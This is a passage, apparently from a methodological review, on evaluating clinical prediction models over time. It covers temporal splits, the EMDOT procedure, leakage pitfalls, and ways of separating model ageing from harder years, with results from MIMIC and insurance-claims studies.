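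In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide patients into random groups and hold out each group in turn. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, used calendar years as the groups instead. Their model estimates each hospital patient's risk of infection with the bacterium *C. difficile* once a day. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017 and chose its settings by performance across the held-out years. When 2014 is held out, the training data can include 2015 to 2017, so the score does not show how a model launched in 2014 would have performed. The method is still a sensible way to avoid settings that suit only one year, and they kept the years from 2018 onwards for the actual test.

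Methodologists generally prefer temporal splits to random ones when the data allow it. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* cites guidance by Moons and colleagues, who call a random split of a single dataset an inefficient form of internal validation. They place temporal validation between internal validation and external validation, such as a test at another hospital.

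### The EMDOT procedure

Zhou, Chen and Lipton built a general procedure called EMDOT (Evaluation on Medical Datasets Over Time) from these designs and released software for it. They applied it to tables of patient data and to chest X-rays. They did not try it on time-series models, but it does not depend on the type of model.

1. Randomly divide the patients in each period t into three sets, so that D_t = D_t^train ∪ D_t^val ∪ D_t^test.
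2. Choose a simulated deployment date t*, and act as though the data end there.
3. Train the model on the union of D_k^train over the chosen periods. For a sliding window these are k = t*−W+1 to t*, and for the full history k = 1 to t*. Tune it on the union of D_k^val over the same periods.
4. Test the model on D_t*^test, which contains held-out patients from the most recent training period, and separately on all of D_k for each k from t*+1 to T.
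5. Repeat for every t* from W to T.

With W = 4 and t* = 6, for example, the model is trained on periods 3 to 6. It is then tested on held-out patients from period 6 and on everyone in periods 7, 8 and so on. Staleness is the time between the last training data and the test data, so in period 8 this model is two periods stale.

The results form a grid with a row for each deployment date and a column for each test period. Each row shows how one model performs as it ages. Each column compares models of different ages on the same patients, and each diagonal compares models of the same age in different years.

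Zhou, Chen and Lipton keep the whole grid because an average over it could hide the year in which something went wrong. Averages by staleness also include fewer models as staleness increases. With 11 yearly periods and W = 4, seven models have a score at a staleness of one year, but only the oldest model has one at seven years. An apparent change at the longest delays may therefore only reflect something peculiar to the earliest training data.

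Tests of forecasting models in finance also roll forward in time, but they usually test each model only on the next period. EMDOT tests each model on every later period because hospitals often keep using a risk score for years. This takes more computing time because researchers may have to train up to T times as many models.

### What can spoil the test

A temporal split can put a person's earlier stay in the training data and a later one in the test data. The model can then benefit from recognising the person, just as it does after a split by row. In the main test set of *Representation Before Training*, 75% of the stays belonged to people with at least two stays in that set.

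However, some of the advantage from having the same patients in the training and test data is real, because a hospital's future patients will include people from its training data. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) allows this overlap. Its model was trained on records up to December 2022 and tested on COVID-19 admissions from 2023, including some patients whose earlier visits were in the training data. To show how the overlap affects results, researchers can report one score for all later patients and another for those who are not in the training data.

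Keeping one stay per patient also removes the overlap, but always keeping the first stay can help make the patients seem to change over time. In the first year of a database, a patient's first recorded stay may be their fifth. Ten years later, the same rule excludes almost everyone who has been in intensive care before. Picking a stay at random, as Guo and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

**Preprocessing.** The list of inputs, like the averages and scales, must come from the training set. Guo and colleagues, for instance, used only training patients to set the boundaries between low and high values and to drop inputs that fewer than 25 patients had. It is easy to overlook this and compile the list from the complete database, which will then include MetaVision's heart-rate item, an input that nobody building a model in 2007 could have used.

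**Inputs from later in the stay.** A temporal split does not expose every kind of leakage. An earlier version of the event-graph model used each patient's total length of stay in intensive care as an input, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. Records from every year include length of stay, so such a model can score just as well on later years and still be useless for patients who are currently in intensive care.

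Diagnosis codes cause the same problem, because hospitals typically assign them at discharge. The event-graph study excludes them, and *Representation Before Training* leaves out billing tables that can change after discharge. But the mortality task in *Wild-Time* uses the codes from an admission to predict death during that same admission, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a model could predict death while the patient is still in hospital.

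A test across years needs a gap between the last training patient's prediction time and the launch date that is at least as long as the outcome window. Suppose a model predicts death within 30 days, and its training data end on 31 December. The full outcome for a patient whose prediction time is 20 December won't be known until 19 January, so a hospital training the model on 31 December could not have used that patient.

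EMDOT's definitions include no gap between training and deployment for outcomes to become known. This makes little difference for deaths in intensive care, but for the cancer registries the outcome is five-year survival. A model with a simulated deployment date of 1990 trains on patients diagnosed in 1990, whose outcomes were not known until 1995. In practice, the model's training data would be about five years old on its first day of use.

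Outcomes can also be incomplete at the end of the test period. *Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons* tested its 30-day and 60-day readmission models on 2,007 patients from January to July 2024, but not its 365-day model, because a full year had not passed.

The knowledge-enriched readmission study labels each patient's last recorded admission "not readmitted". This is reasonable for most patients, since years of records may follow, but those discharged in the database's last 30 days may have been readmitted after the records end. A random split spreads these doubtful labels across all the sets, whereas a temporal split puts them all in the last test period. If that period is three years long, doubtful labels make up about 3% of its discharges for a 30-day outcome, but about a third for a one-year outcome.

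MIMIC-IV avoids this problem for deaths within a year of discharge, because Johnson and colleagues collected death records two years after the last discharge in the database. They remove dates of death more than a year after a patient's last discharge, so the database can't be used to reliably test predictions of longer survival.

Datasets that contain only finished cases have a related bias. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026), which studied trials rather than patients, found that splitting by start date filled the test set with short trials, because longer ones were still running and so were missing from the data. Ordering the trials by completion date reduced this bias. In hospital data, the last weeks of admissions may contain only short stays if the database leaves out patients who have not been discharged. Dropping those weeks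 is simpler than ordering stays by discharge date, because the hospital will make its predictions soon after admission, before anyone knows that date.

**Tuning on the test years.** Researchers who try ten models on the patients of 2017–2019 and publish the best result have tuned on those patients, even though no model trained on them. Guo and colleagues needed validation data that resembled the test period, so they used patients from 2014–2016, the group just before it. Ötles and colleagues set their alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of risk in 2018–19 and kept it for 2019–20. If they had recalculated the percentile each year, the model would always have flagged about 5% of cases, hiding any general rise or fall in predicted risk.

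Some models are pretrained, meaning they learn general patterns from a large collection of records, without outcome labels, before training on a specific task. If that collection includes the test years, the model has already trained on item codes and treatments that were new in those years. For this reason, the model in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* uses only records up to December 2022 for all its training. This problem is harder to avoid with general-purpose language models. Even if a researcher fine-tunes one only on records from before 2019, its original training text probably includes articles about COVID-19.

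A test year may have too few events to measure a model's performance precisely. *Development and internal validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports an AUROC of 1.000 for predicting dialysis among 120 kidney patients admitted in 2024. Judging from the published scores, about 33 of them needed dialysis. Even if the model identifies all 33, its true sensitivity could be as low as about 91%. A perfect score is also a reason to check whether one of the inputs reveals the outcome. Zhou, Chen and Lipton trained on a window of four periods instead of one to have enough events. Test years are harder to pool, because pooling them hides the changes that the test is supposed to find.

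### A design for an invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital has intensive-care records from January 2015 to December 2025, which its staff extracted at the end of January 2026. Its doctors want a model that predicts, 24 hours after a patient arrives in intensive care, whether the patient will die in hospital within the next seven days. About 4,000 adults a year are still in intensive care at 24 hours, and 280 (7%) die in hospital within the next seven days. The hospital replaced its record software in June 2021. It plans to launch the model in 2026 and use it for two years before retraining it.

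The analysts reserve 2024 and 2025 for the final test and make all their choices with data from 2015 to 2023. They simulate six launches, one after each year from 2018 to 2023. For each launch, they train one model on the last four years of data and another on the full history. These two periods are the same for the first launch. The table gives the staleness of each test in years.

| Last training year | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (final) | 2025 (final) |
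|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2019 | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2020 | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2021 | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2022 | | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2023 | | | | | | 1 | 2 |

The analysts use the 15 tests on 2019–2023 to choose the type of model and to decide between the four-year window and the full history. Because they choose whatever did best, those scores will be slightly too good. The last row matches the hospital's plan most closely because it tests a model in its first and second years of use, on patients whose data weren't used to make any of the choices.

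For every launch, the analysts recalculate averages and scales from that model's training patients. They drop training patients whose prediction time falls after 24 December of the last training year, because those patients' seven-day outcomes were not yet known on New Year's Eve. This removes about 2% of one year's patients. If they were predicting death within a year, a model launched in January 2024 could use patients only up to the end of 2022, and they could not run the test on 2025 until January 2027.

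The researchers keep returning patients in the later years but also report results for patients who are new to each model. They set the alarm threshold on held-out patients from 2023 and then keep it fixed. If they want to pretrain a network on the hospital's own records, they must do so separately for each launch, using only records up to the cutoff for that launch's training data.

The analysts must decide separately how to handle the software change, because models from the first three launches were trained without data from the new system. They can match the old items to the new ones by hand, which is fair if staff would have done so before the switch, but they should also report the results without matching. The last row doesn't include a software change, so a good result there is no evidence that the model would still work after the next one.

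Next, the analysts check how precise the scores will be. If the AUROC is about 0.85, a standard approximation gives a 95% margin of roughly ±0.03 for a whole year with 280 deaths, so a fall of 0.03 from one year to the next could easily be chance. The in-distribution test is less precise if it contains only 15% of the patients from the last training year, because it then has about 42 deaths and a margin of ±0.07. The analysts can narrow that margin by dividing that year's patients into five groups and holding out each group in turn, so that all 280 deaths count. A low score for every model in one column may only mean that the year was hard to predict.

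After the final test, the hospital will probably retrain the chosen type of model on all the data up to the end of 2025 and launch that version. Nobody will have tested this version on a later year. The analysts have tested only their method of building models, at six points in the past, so the hospital can first measure the new model's own performance on patients from 2026.

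## How is an outdated model told apart from a harder year?

A model can score worse on later patients because it is out of date, or because those patients are harder for any model to rank. For example, if a hospital opens a ward for moderately ill patients, the patients left in intensive care will be more alike. Even a model trained on their own records will then be worse at distinguishing those who die from those who survive. The size and meaning of a drop in score depend on what is being compared.

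Let A(t,τ) be the score, such as the AUROC, of a model trained on period t and tested on held-out patients from period τ. "Mix" means a random sample of patients from all years.

| Comparison | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same model on its own training years | A(t,t) − A(t,τ) | Does the model do as well as it did when it was new? |
| A fresh comparison model | A(τ,τ) − A(t,τ) | How much better would a model trained on the later period do? |
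| A random-split model | A(mix,mix) − A(t,τ) | By how much would a test on mixed years overstate the later score? |

Only the fresh-model comparison tests both models on the same patients. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts in images, text and other data, notes that the other two comparisons are simple and need little data from the later period, but don't control for differences between the test sets.

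### Splitting a fall of 0.04

An invented model has an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out patients from its own year and 0.78 on patients from a later year. A fresh model trained on the later year scores 0.79 on the same later patients. The fall has two parts:

A(t,t) − A(t,τ) = [A(t,t) − A(τ,τ)] + [A(τ,τ) − A(t,τ)]

0.04 = 0.03 + 0.01

Of the 0.04 fall, 0.01 is due to the model being outdated and 0.03 to a harder year, so retraining would recover about a quarter of it. The own-year comparison still matters to the staff, who expected 0.82 and are getting 0.78 whatever the cause. If a random split of both years gives 0.81, it overstates the later score by 0.03 and doesn't show why the score fell.

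The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the fresh model scored 0.85, the later year would be 0.03 easier and the old model would be 0.07 behind the fresh one, even though the old model's score had fallen by only 0.04.

In real data, an outdated model can account for most of a fall in performance. Ji and colleagues used insurance claims to predict new headache diagnoses with a model from 2019. Its AUROC fell from 0.638 in 2019 to 0.616 in 2020, when a new model reached 0.634. The new model therefore recovered 0.018 of the 0.022 fall, so about four-fifths of the fall came from the old model being outdated.

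A large change in the patients makes the own-year comparison especially hard to interpret. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasting clinical assessments, trains on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic and tests on data from during it. The prevalence of recorded gastrointestinal dysfunction rises from 26.5% in the training data to 53.8% in the test data, and that of cerebral dysfunction from 42.3% to 69.2%. The paper therefore presents its result as a measure of robustness to a different mix of patients, not to elapsed time alone.

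### Limits of the fresh model

A fresh model may score below what is attainable, because it often has fewer patients to learn from. At the invented hospital from the previous section, four years of training data contain 1,120 deaths. One year contains 280, or 224 if the analysts hold out a fifth of the patients for testing. Suppose this shortage lowers the fresh model's score from an attainable 0.81 to 0.79. Comparing the old model's 0.78 with the fresh model's score would then put the loss from being outdated at 0.01, when it is really 0.03. Guo and colleagues, who trained fresh models for each period of MIMIC-IV, found some cases in which a model trained on data from 2008–2016 was no worse than one trained on data from 2017–2019.

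Less informative inputs can also make a year look harder. If a laboratory starts reporting lactate six hours later than before, a newly trained model lacks the early results too, so its score falls and the calculation attributes the loss to a harder year. The patients may be no harder for a doctor to assess, and the hospital might be able to fix the delay. "Harder" here means only harder for this type of model with these recorded inputs. Ötles and colleagues separately estimate how much of a drop in performance comes from changes in the data pipeline.

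A newer model can also outperform an older one because it has learned a new way of recording outcomes. This happened in Ji and colleagues' data when laboratories switched to a new kidney-function formula, whose results were recorded separately. After the researchers merged the results from both formulas into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 data, so the 2017 model was not really outdated.

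Training a fresh model requires outcomes from the later period, which a hospital does not have on launch day. The own-year comparison also has to wait for the outcome window to pass, but it can give a warning sooner because it does not require enough new data to train a second model.

One variant replaces the fresh model with a model trained on earlier and later records together. Yao and colleagues tried this on their two MIMIC-IV tasks, and the results differed between them. For predicting death in hospital, the outdated model's AUROC fell from 0.91 on the years it was trained on to 0.73 on later years, while the mixed-years model scored 0.91 on the later patients. This suggests that the later patients were no harder to predict. However, their main design tests on every later patient, so the mixed-years model may have been trained on some of the patients it was tested on.

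For readmission within 15 days, the outdated model's accuracy fell from 73% to 61%, and the mixed-years model scored only 57% on the later patients. Yao and colleagues conclude that harder data do not explain the falls in their benchmark, but the readmission result does not support this. They also chose the cutoff year for each dataset that gave the largest gap between own-year and later scores. This can favour a cutoff followed by harder years as easily as one followed by a real change in what a model needs to learn.

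### A scan of 1,010 prediction tasks

Ji and colleagues applied the fresh-model comparison on a much larger scale, using insurance claims mostly from Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Each model was a logistic regression that predicted whether an outcome would occur in the next three months. It used more than 15,000 inputs, mainly yes-or-no indicators of what the claims had recorded in the past 30 days, and no time series. The 242 outcomes were 100 first diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures.

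The scan uses data from 2015 to 2020, and each task compares one outcome in one year with the same outcome the year before. The 142 laboratory and procedure outcomes have five comparisons each, for 710 tasks. The 100 diagnosis outcomes have three each, for 300 tasks, because the researchers needed a longer history to confirm that a diagnosis was the first.

Ji and colleagues define temporal shift by its effect on performance, which is narrower than any change in P(X,Y). For year t, it occurs when

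φ_t(f_t) − φ_t(f_(t−1)) > 0

Here f_t is the model trained on year t, f_(t−1) is the model trained on the year before, and φ_t is the AUROC on patients from year t. AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, so a change that preserves the ranking does not count, even if it makes the predicted risks too high or too low.

They tested each task in four steps:

1. **Screening.** At least 25 validation patients must have the outcome in each year, and each model must beat chance on its own year. The new model must also do significantly better than the old one on validation patients from the later year.
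2. **Permutation test.** The researchers convert both models' predictions for the test patients to ranks. For each patient, they randomly either swap the two models' ranks or leave them alone, then recalculate the difference in AUROC. All of one patient's rows move together because they are not independent. After 2,000 rounds, the p-value is (1 + m)/2001, where m is the number of rounds that gave a larger difference than the real one. If the models are equally good, swapping their ranks should make little difference, so the real gap should not stand out.
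3. **False-discovery control.** With 1,010 separate tests at the usual 5% level, chance alone could produce about 50 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the n p-values and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05 × k/n. It then accepts the k smallest, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%.
4. **Minimum size.** The new model's AUROC must be more than 0.01 higher than the old model's.

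In the whole population, 98 tasks (9.7%) met all these conditions. Of these, 62 were in 2020, about a quarter of that year's 242 tasks. In the earlier years, only 36 of 768 tasks (4.7%) shifted. Of those, 32 involved laboratory results, and some of these shifted because of changes in recording. For diagnoses and procedures before the pandemic, a one-year-old model was therefore rarely more than 0.01 behind. But the scan compares only neighbouring years, so a model that lost 0.008 a year would never count as shifted, although it could be 0.04 behind after five years.

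A large change in care can have a small effect on the overall score. In 2016, the share of recently discharged nursing-facility patients who went on to receive nursing care within three months rose from 16% to 55%. Yet the 2015 model's AUROC for nursing care in 2016 was 0.931, compared with 0.944 for the new model. Recent discharges made up only 0.04% of the rows, so most of the ranking did not depend on them.

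### Where the two comparisons disagree

Ji and colleagues repeated the scan with the own-year comparison, which flags a task if last year's model scores significantly lower this year than it did last year. It flagged 72 tasks, but only 37 of them were among the 98 that the fresh-model comparison had flagged.

| | Own-year comparison: shift | Own-year comparison: no shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh-model comparison: shift** | 37 | 61 |
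| **Fresh-model comparison: no shift** | 35 | 877 |

One of the 35 tasks in the bottom-left cell was predicting a high prothrombin time, a laboratory result that can indicate slow clotting. The 2017 model's AUROC fell in 2018, but the 2018 model did about as well on the same patients, so retraining would not have helped.

Colonoscopy in 2020 shows the opposite pattern. The share of patients who had one within three months fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, so the own-year comparison showed no decline. But the 2020 model scored much higher still, which means the 2019 model was outdated and its score rose because 2020 was an easier year to predict.

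Some of the disagreement probably comes from tasks close to the 0.01 threshold. Even so, a hospital that retrained whenever its model's score fell would often gain little and would miss many cases where retraining would help.

### Searching for affected subgroups

Because an overall score can hide a change that affects few people, Ji and colleagues also searched for affected subgroups. They labeled each row from the later year by whether the old model's prediction was further from the outcome (had a higher loss) than the new model's. They then trained a decision tree to predict these labels. The rows where the tree predicted a higher loss for the old model formed the subgroup, and the researchers repeated the tests on held-out patients in this subgroup. They found an affected subgroup in 93.0% of tasks.

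This figure is much weaker evidence of change than it looks, because the tree could use the outcome as well as the inputs to define subgroups, which can make a new model look better even when nothing has changed. Ji and colleagues give a sensible reason for including the outcome. If cancer screening starts at 45 instead of 50, an old model will miss cancers in the newly screened group, so the affected patients are those aged 45 to 50 who are diagnosed with cancer.

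In a hypothetical population, two equally large groups, A and B, both have a true risk of 10% every year. The old model predicts 10% for everyone. Through chance variation in its training data, the new model predicts 11% for group A and 9% for group B. The new model is therefore closer to the outcome for people in A who have the event and people in B who do not. In a subgroup of only these people, everyone with the event has a predicted risk of 11% and everyone without it has 9%, so the new model's AUROC is 1, while the old model's is 0.5. In the whole population, both models have an AUROC of 0.5. Using held-out patients does not solve the problem, because selecting those for whom the new model is closer to the outcome picks out the same favourable cases.

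A preliminary experiment by Ji and colleagues fits this explanation. On the five most frequent diagnoses, decision trees found 14 affected subgroups and logistic regressions found none. Yet the logistic regressions better predicted where the old model did worse (AUROC 0.988 against 0.960). Unlike a logistic regression without interaction terms, a tree can represent a condition such as "in A with the event, or in B without it". Ji and colleagues chose trees for the full scan because they found the largest number of affected subgroups.

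Ji and colleagues checked, for one outcome, that the differences in loss were more than noise. The losses of models from 2015 and 2016 differed more than those of two models trained on different selections of patients from 2016. However, the two 2016 models shared about two-thirds of their training patients, which would make them unusually similar. A stronger check would be to run the whole subgroup search on models trained on separate halves of the same year's patients. If that search also found subgroups in most tasks, the 93% would be little evidence of an effect of time. Without such a check, the 93% is best read as the share of tasks in which a flexible search, partly using hindsight, could find cases that favoured the newer model.

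*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method for finding subgroups of patients for whom a model performs worse in a new setting. The subgroups are defined by inputs alone, so staff could identify the affected patients when making a prediction. To avoid trivial findings, users first choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of performance that matter. SHIFT then tests for subgroups harmed by a changed mix of patients and, separately, for subgroups harmed by changed outcomes among patients with the same inputs. It compares one model's errors in two settings rather than comparing an old model with a newly trained one, so it can flag a subgroup for which retraining would not help if outcomes have become less predictable from the same inputs.

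### Measuring adaptation separately from difficulty

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose several metrics based on the fresh-model comparison. They tested them on school yearbook portraits and satellite images, so their results are not evidence about medical models, but hospitals could use the same formulas. The basic one is the temporal transfer ratio:

g(t,τ) = A(t,τ) / A(τ,τ), capped at 1

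For the invented model, the ratio is 0.78/0.79, or 99%. Iovine and colleagues calculate the ratio from accuracy. It needs more care with AUROC, because a model that guesses at random already scores 0.5. Counting only the part above 0.5 gives 0.28/0.29, or 97%.

The temporal adaptation score is a model's average accuracy over several later periods divided by the average accuracy of fresh models for those periods. One yearbook model from around 1970 was about 99% accurate on its own year and 77% accurate later, but its adaptation score was about 90%, which implies that fresh models averaged roughly 86%. Harder years therefore explain about 13 of the 22 percentage points lost, and the model's age explains about 9.

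Two other metrics measure how long a model lasts. The stability horizon is the longest delay at which the transfer ratio still meets a chosen threshold. For the satellite images, Iovine and colleagues set this threshold at 0.6, so a model could lose 40% of the attainable accuracy and still count as stable. A hospital would need a much higher threshold. The drift horizon adds up the differences between a model's later accuracy and its accuracy on its own year until the total passes a limit. This again compares accuracy across different years, so a harder year can push the total past the limit even if the model is not outdated. An easier year can do the same, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference.

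Comparing an older model with a newly trained one can also make a weak method look good. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares clinical models with "newborn" versions trained by the same method and tested on data from the same calendar year. Maximin, a method that optimises for the worst case, lost only 1.77% over eight years when trained at one US health system and tested at another. This was the slowest long-term decline of any method, but maximin's newborn models also had the lowest worst-case score, an AUROC of 0.731. A hospital choosing between methods therefore needs to know their scores in later years as well as their rates of decline.

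## How much accuracy do models lose on later years?

Published losses range from almost nothing to 0.29 in AUROC, and a loss that large can leave a good model barely better than guessing. The largest losses follow changes in how a hospital or insurer records data. When recording stays the same, the loss depends on the task. At the MIMIC hospital, models that predicted death in intensive care lost little accuracy for years, while a sepsis model lost enough for staff to notice more false alarms.

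### The 2008 software change

Nestor and colleagues used data from the first 24 hours of each MIMIC-III stay to predict death in intensive care (7.4% of stays) and a stay of more than three days (47.1%). Their four models were logistic regression, a random forest, and two sequence models, an LSTM and a GRU-D.

The table shows AUROCs for models trained on raw inputs, where each item code in the record software is a separate input. The later-year results come from the full-history design, which retrains the models every year and tests them on 2003 to 2012. The largest drop is the AUROC for 2003 minus the lowest AUROC in any later year.

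| Model | Death: random split | Death: later-year average | Death: largest drop | Long stay: random split | Long stay: later-year average | Long stay: largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

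Scores for predicting death fell rapidly when the new item codes arrived in 2008. Yearly retraining could not prevent this, because a model trained on records through 2007 had never seen the new codes. Most models also recovered slowly once new records joined the training data, probably because old records still outnumbered them. The GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data, and Nestor and colleagues suggest that its explicit handling of missing values may have helped. The LSTM also reads the hours in order but had the second-largest drop, so reading them in order was not enough by itself.

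The forest's scores varied more from year to year than the averages suggest. Their standard deviation was 0.13 across the later years, compared with 0.02 across random splits. A hospital using this model would have had several years of good predictions, followed by a year of very poor ones.

A small drop may reflect a weak starting point rather than robustness. Logistic regression had the smallest drop for death, but it averaged only 0.64. A model that starts near 0.7 can lose only about 0.2 before its predictions are worthless.

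Chance also inflates the largest drop, because that figure comes from the worst of nine later years. The data contain roughly 1,600 deaths over 12 years, or about 135 a year. With that many deaths, a yearly AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% margin of about ±0.04, and the largest drop would average around 0.03 even if nothing had changed. The forest's largest drop was 0.29, far more than that average.

The best evidence that the new codes caused the fall comes from merging the old and new codes for each measurement. When Nestor and colleagues did this, the forest's largest drop in accuracy for predicting death shrank from 0.29 to 0.06, and chance could account for about half of the remaining drop. The patients of 2008 were therefore not much harder to assess than those of earlier years.

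Merging the codes also helps to explain the gap between random splits and later years. With the raw inputs, the forest's random-split score exceeded its later-year average by 0.054. After merging, the difference was only 0.017, so most of the forest's gap came from the recording change. Part of the gap could also come from the amount of training data. Each random split trained a model on half of the 21,877 stays, whereas the model tested on 2003 had only about a tenth as much data as the one tested on 2012. For the other three models, a gap of 0.04 to 0.07 remained after merging, which could reflect real drift or the small early training sets.

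The losses also differed between groups of patients. The GRU-D's predictions of death deteriorated faster for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, than for privately insured patients. Scores for the smaller ethnic and insurance groups fluctuated from year to year, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

### What a fall of 0.09 means for 100 patients

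Guo and colleagues looked at change within a single record system by using MIMIC-IV, whose intensive-care records come only from the newer software. They trained feedforward networks, which did not take sequences as input, on patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on each later three-year group.

Guo and colleagues measured the change in performance against a new model trained on data from 2017–2019. Sepsis predictions worsened most, with AUROC falling by 0.090. Predictions of a long stay also worsened noticeably, while predictions of death and invasive ventilation changed less.

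The published 95% interval for the sepsis drop, 0.080 to 0.101, looks too narrow. Only about 114 patients in the 2017–2019 test set developed sepsis, and chance variation among so few cases would normally make the interval several times as wide. Guo and colleagues averaged 20 networks for each result, so the interval may mainly reflect differences among those networks. A large loss is still likely, but it could easily be 0.05 or 0.12.

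To show what the change would mean on a ward, the paper uses a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. In this example, staff act when a patient's predicted risk is above 10%.

| Model and test years | Sepsis cases missed (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 | 22% |
| Old model, 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 | 16% |
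| Fresh model, 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 | 23% |

Per 100 patients, the old model missed about one more case and raised about seven more false alarms in 2017–2019 than it had when new. A nurse who once answered between four and five alarms for every real case would now answer about six. The data contain roughly 2,400 eligible patients a year for that period, so the change amounts to about 21 more missed cases and 170 more false alarms a year.

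The fresh model did about as well on the later patients as the old model had done on its own patients. This means the later patients were not much harder to assess, and most of the loss came from the old model being outdated. However, all these counts depend on the 10% threshold, so some of the extra false alarms may come from predicted risks that had become too high.

Guo and colleagues did not investigate why the tasks differed. One plausible reason is that hospitals record a death the same way every year, whereas a sepsis label depends on which tests and treatments staff order, and the length of a stay depends partly on when doctors choose to discharge people. The event rates are consistent with this, at least for length of stay. Between 2008–2010 and 2017–2019, the share of patients who died within the window barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.2%, while the share with a long stay rose from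 29.8% to 35.2% and the share with sepsis fell from 12.7% to 10.6%. A change in the event rate does not by itself worsen a model's ranking of patients, but it can be a sign that the outcome now means something slightly different.

### Why studies of MIMIC-IV disagree

Four studies have tested models on later years of MIMIC-IV, and their results on predicting death appear to conflict. None of them used hourly measurements as a sequence.

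| Study | Model | Inputs | Result for predicting death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Feedforward network | Summaries of the first four hours and earlier history | Small change by 2017–2019 |
| Zhou, Chen and Lipton | Logistic regression, boosted trees, feedforward network | One row of data per patient | Roughly stable over the years |
| Yao and colleagues | Transformer | Diagnosis and treatment codes | AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.73 |
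| Fernández-Narro | Random forests and boosted trees | Demographic details and broad groups of codes | Better within each coding period than across the change |

Zhou, Chen and Lipton applied their EMDOT procedure to 53,050 patients, of whom 3,334 died in intensive care. Logistic regression had the highest AUROC, 0.935, in a random split and remained the best of their three models as the training data aged. The scores changed little over time.

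Yao and colleagues found a much larger loss. Their transformer scored roughly 0.91 in the training years, 0.80 in 2014–2016 and 0.66 in 2017–2019. They report an average of 0.73 across the two later periods, a score of 0.66 for the worse one and a decline over time, which together imply the 0.80 and the order of the two periods.

This pattern could reflect gradual ageing, the kind of shift Yao and colleagues set out to collect, or a sudden change in diagnosis codes. They describe their inputs as ICD-9 codes, but the period after the switch to ICD-10 makes up about 40% of 2014–2016 and all of 2017–2019. If a model fails only on records from after the switch, its score will fall partway in the first period and further in the second. The recovery to 0.91 when the training data included all the years also fits a coding change, because that model could learn from stays before and after the switch.

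The size of the fall is also uncertain. The later-year AUROC of 0.73 is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with less than 0.01 for the training years. A hospital that trained only one transformer could not have learned from a test on the training years whether its model would do better or worse than average on later years.

Fernández-Narro also used codes to predict death in hospital, but trained separate models for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on every year, including years before its training data. About 2.9% of admissions ended in death. Models did better when their training and test years fell on the same side of the change to ICD-10 than when the change lay between them. However, the precision (positive predictive value) of boosted trees stayed much the same throughout.

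Most of the 61 inputs were broad groups that combine old and new codes, so grouping the codes did not remove the break. Fernández-Narro also showed that the years fell into similar clusters whether clustered by the data or by the models' scores, with p-values mostly between 0.02 and 0.03. This evidence is weaker than it appears because the test treats the 12 years as independent, although neighbouring years tend to be alike. Two quantities that drifted steadily would each split into early and late groups even if neither affected the other.

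The type of input explains much of the disagreement. The two studies that relied mainly on diagnosis and procedure codes found a loss of accuracy, and both covered a change of code list. Guo and colleagues also used earlier codes, but their networks had laboratory results and charted measurements as well, and a blood pressure of 80 means much the same in 2018 as in 2010.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the outcome being predicted. Guo and colleagues' results for death broadly agree with the stable results from Zhou, Chen and Lipton, but their results for sepsis alone would seem to contradict that stability.

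Some of the apparent differences come from how the loss was measured. The sepsis drop is the gap between an old model and a newly trained one, the fall from 0.91 to 0.73 is the change in one model's score between years, and the drop of 0.29 in MIMIC-III is measured from the 2003 score. For readmission, Yao and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the alarm threshold and on how many patients return to hospital, so their fall of 12 percentage points is not comparable to a fall of 0.12 in AUROC. Their choice of cutoff year also exaggerates both of their results.

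MIMIC-IV's coarse dates can smooth out a sudden change, but they could hardly hide a lasting loss. If a model's AUROC fell permanently by 0.1 in 2015, it would still be low in 2017–2019.

The worst result from MIMIC-III cannot recur in MIMIC-IV, which does not include the CareVue records. The stable results on MIMIC-IV apply to a hospital that kept the same intensive-care software for more than a decade. Two results from 2026 are encouraging for such a hospital. Pike's models and the boosted trees in the event-graph study still ranked later patients well by risk of death, with AUROCs of about 0.87 and 0.91. However, these figures don't measure how much accuracy the models lost, and none of the models read the measurements as a sequence.

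### A new code list in US insurance claims

The change to ICD-10 also affected models that read a patient's visits in order. Lee and colleagues used insurance claims for 1.18 million people with coronary artery disease (narrowed heart arteries) to predict heart failure and stroke up to a year ahead. They trained a neural network on patients whose prediction dates fell before the end of 2013, then calculated its AUROC for each later month.

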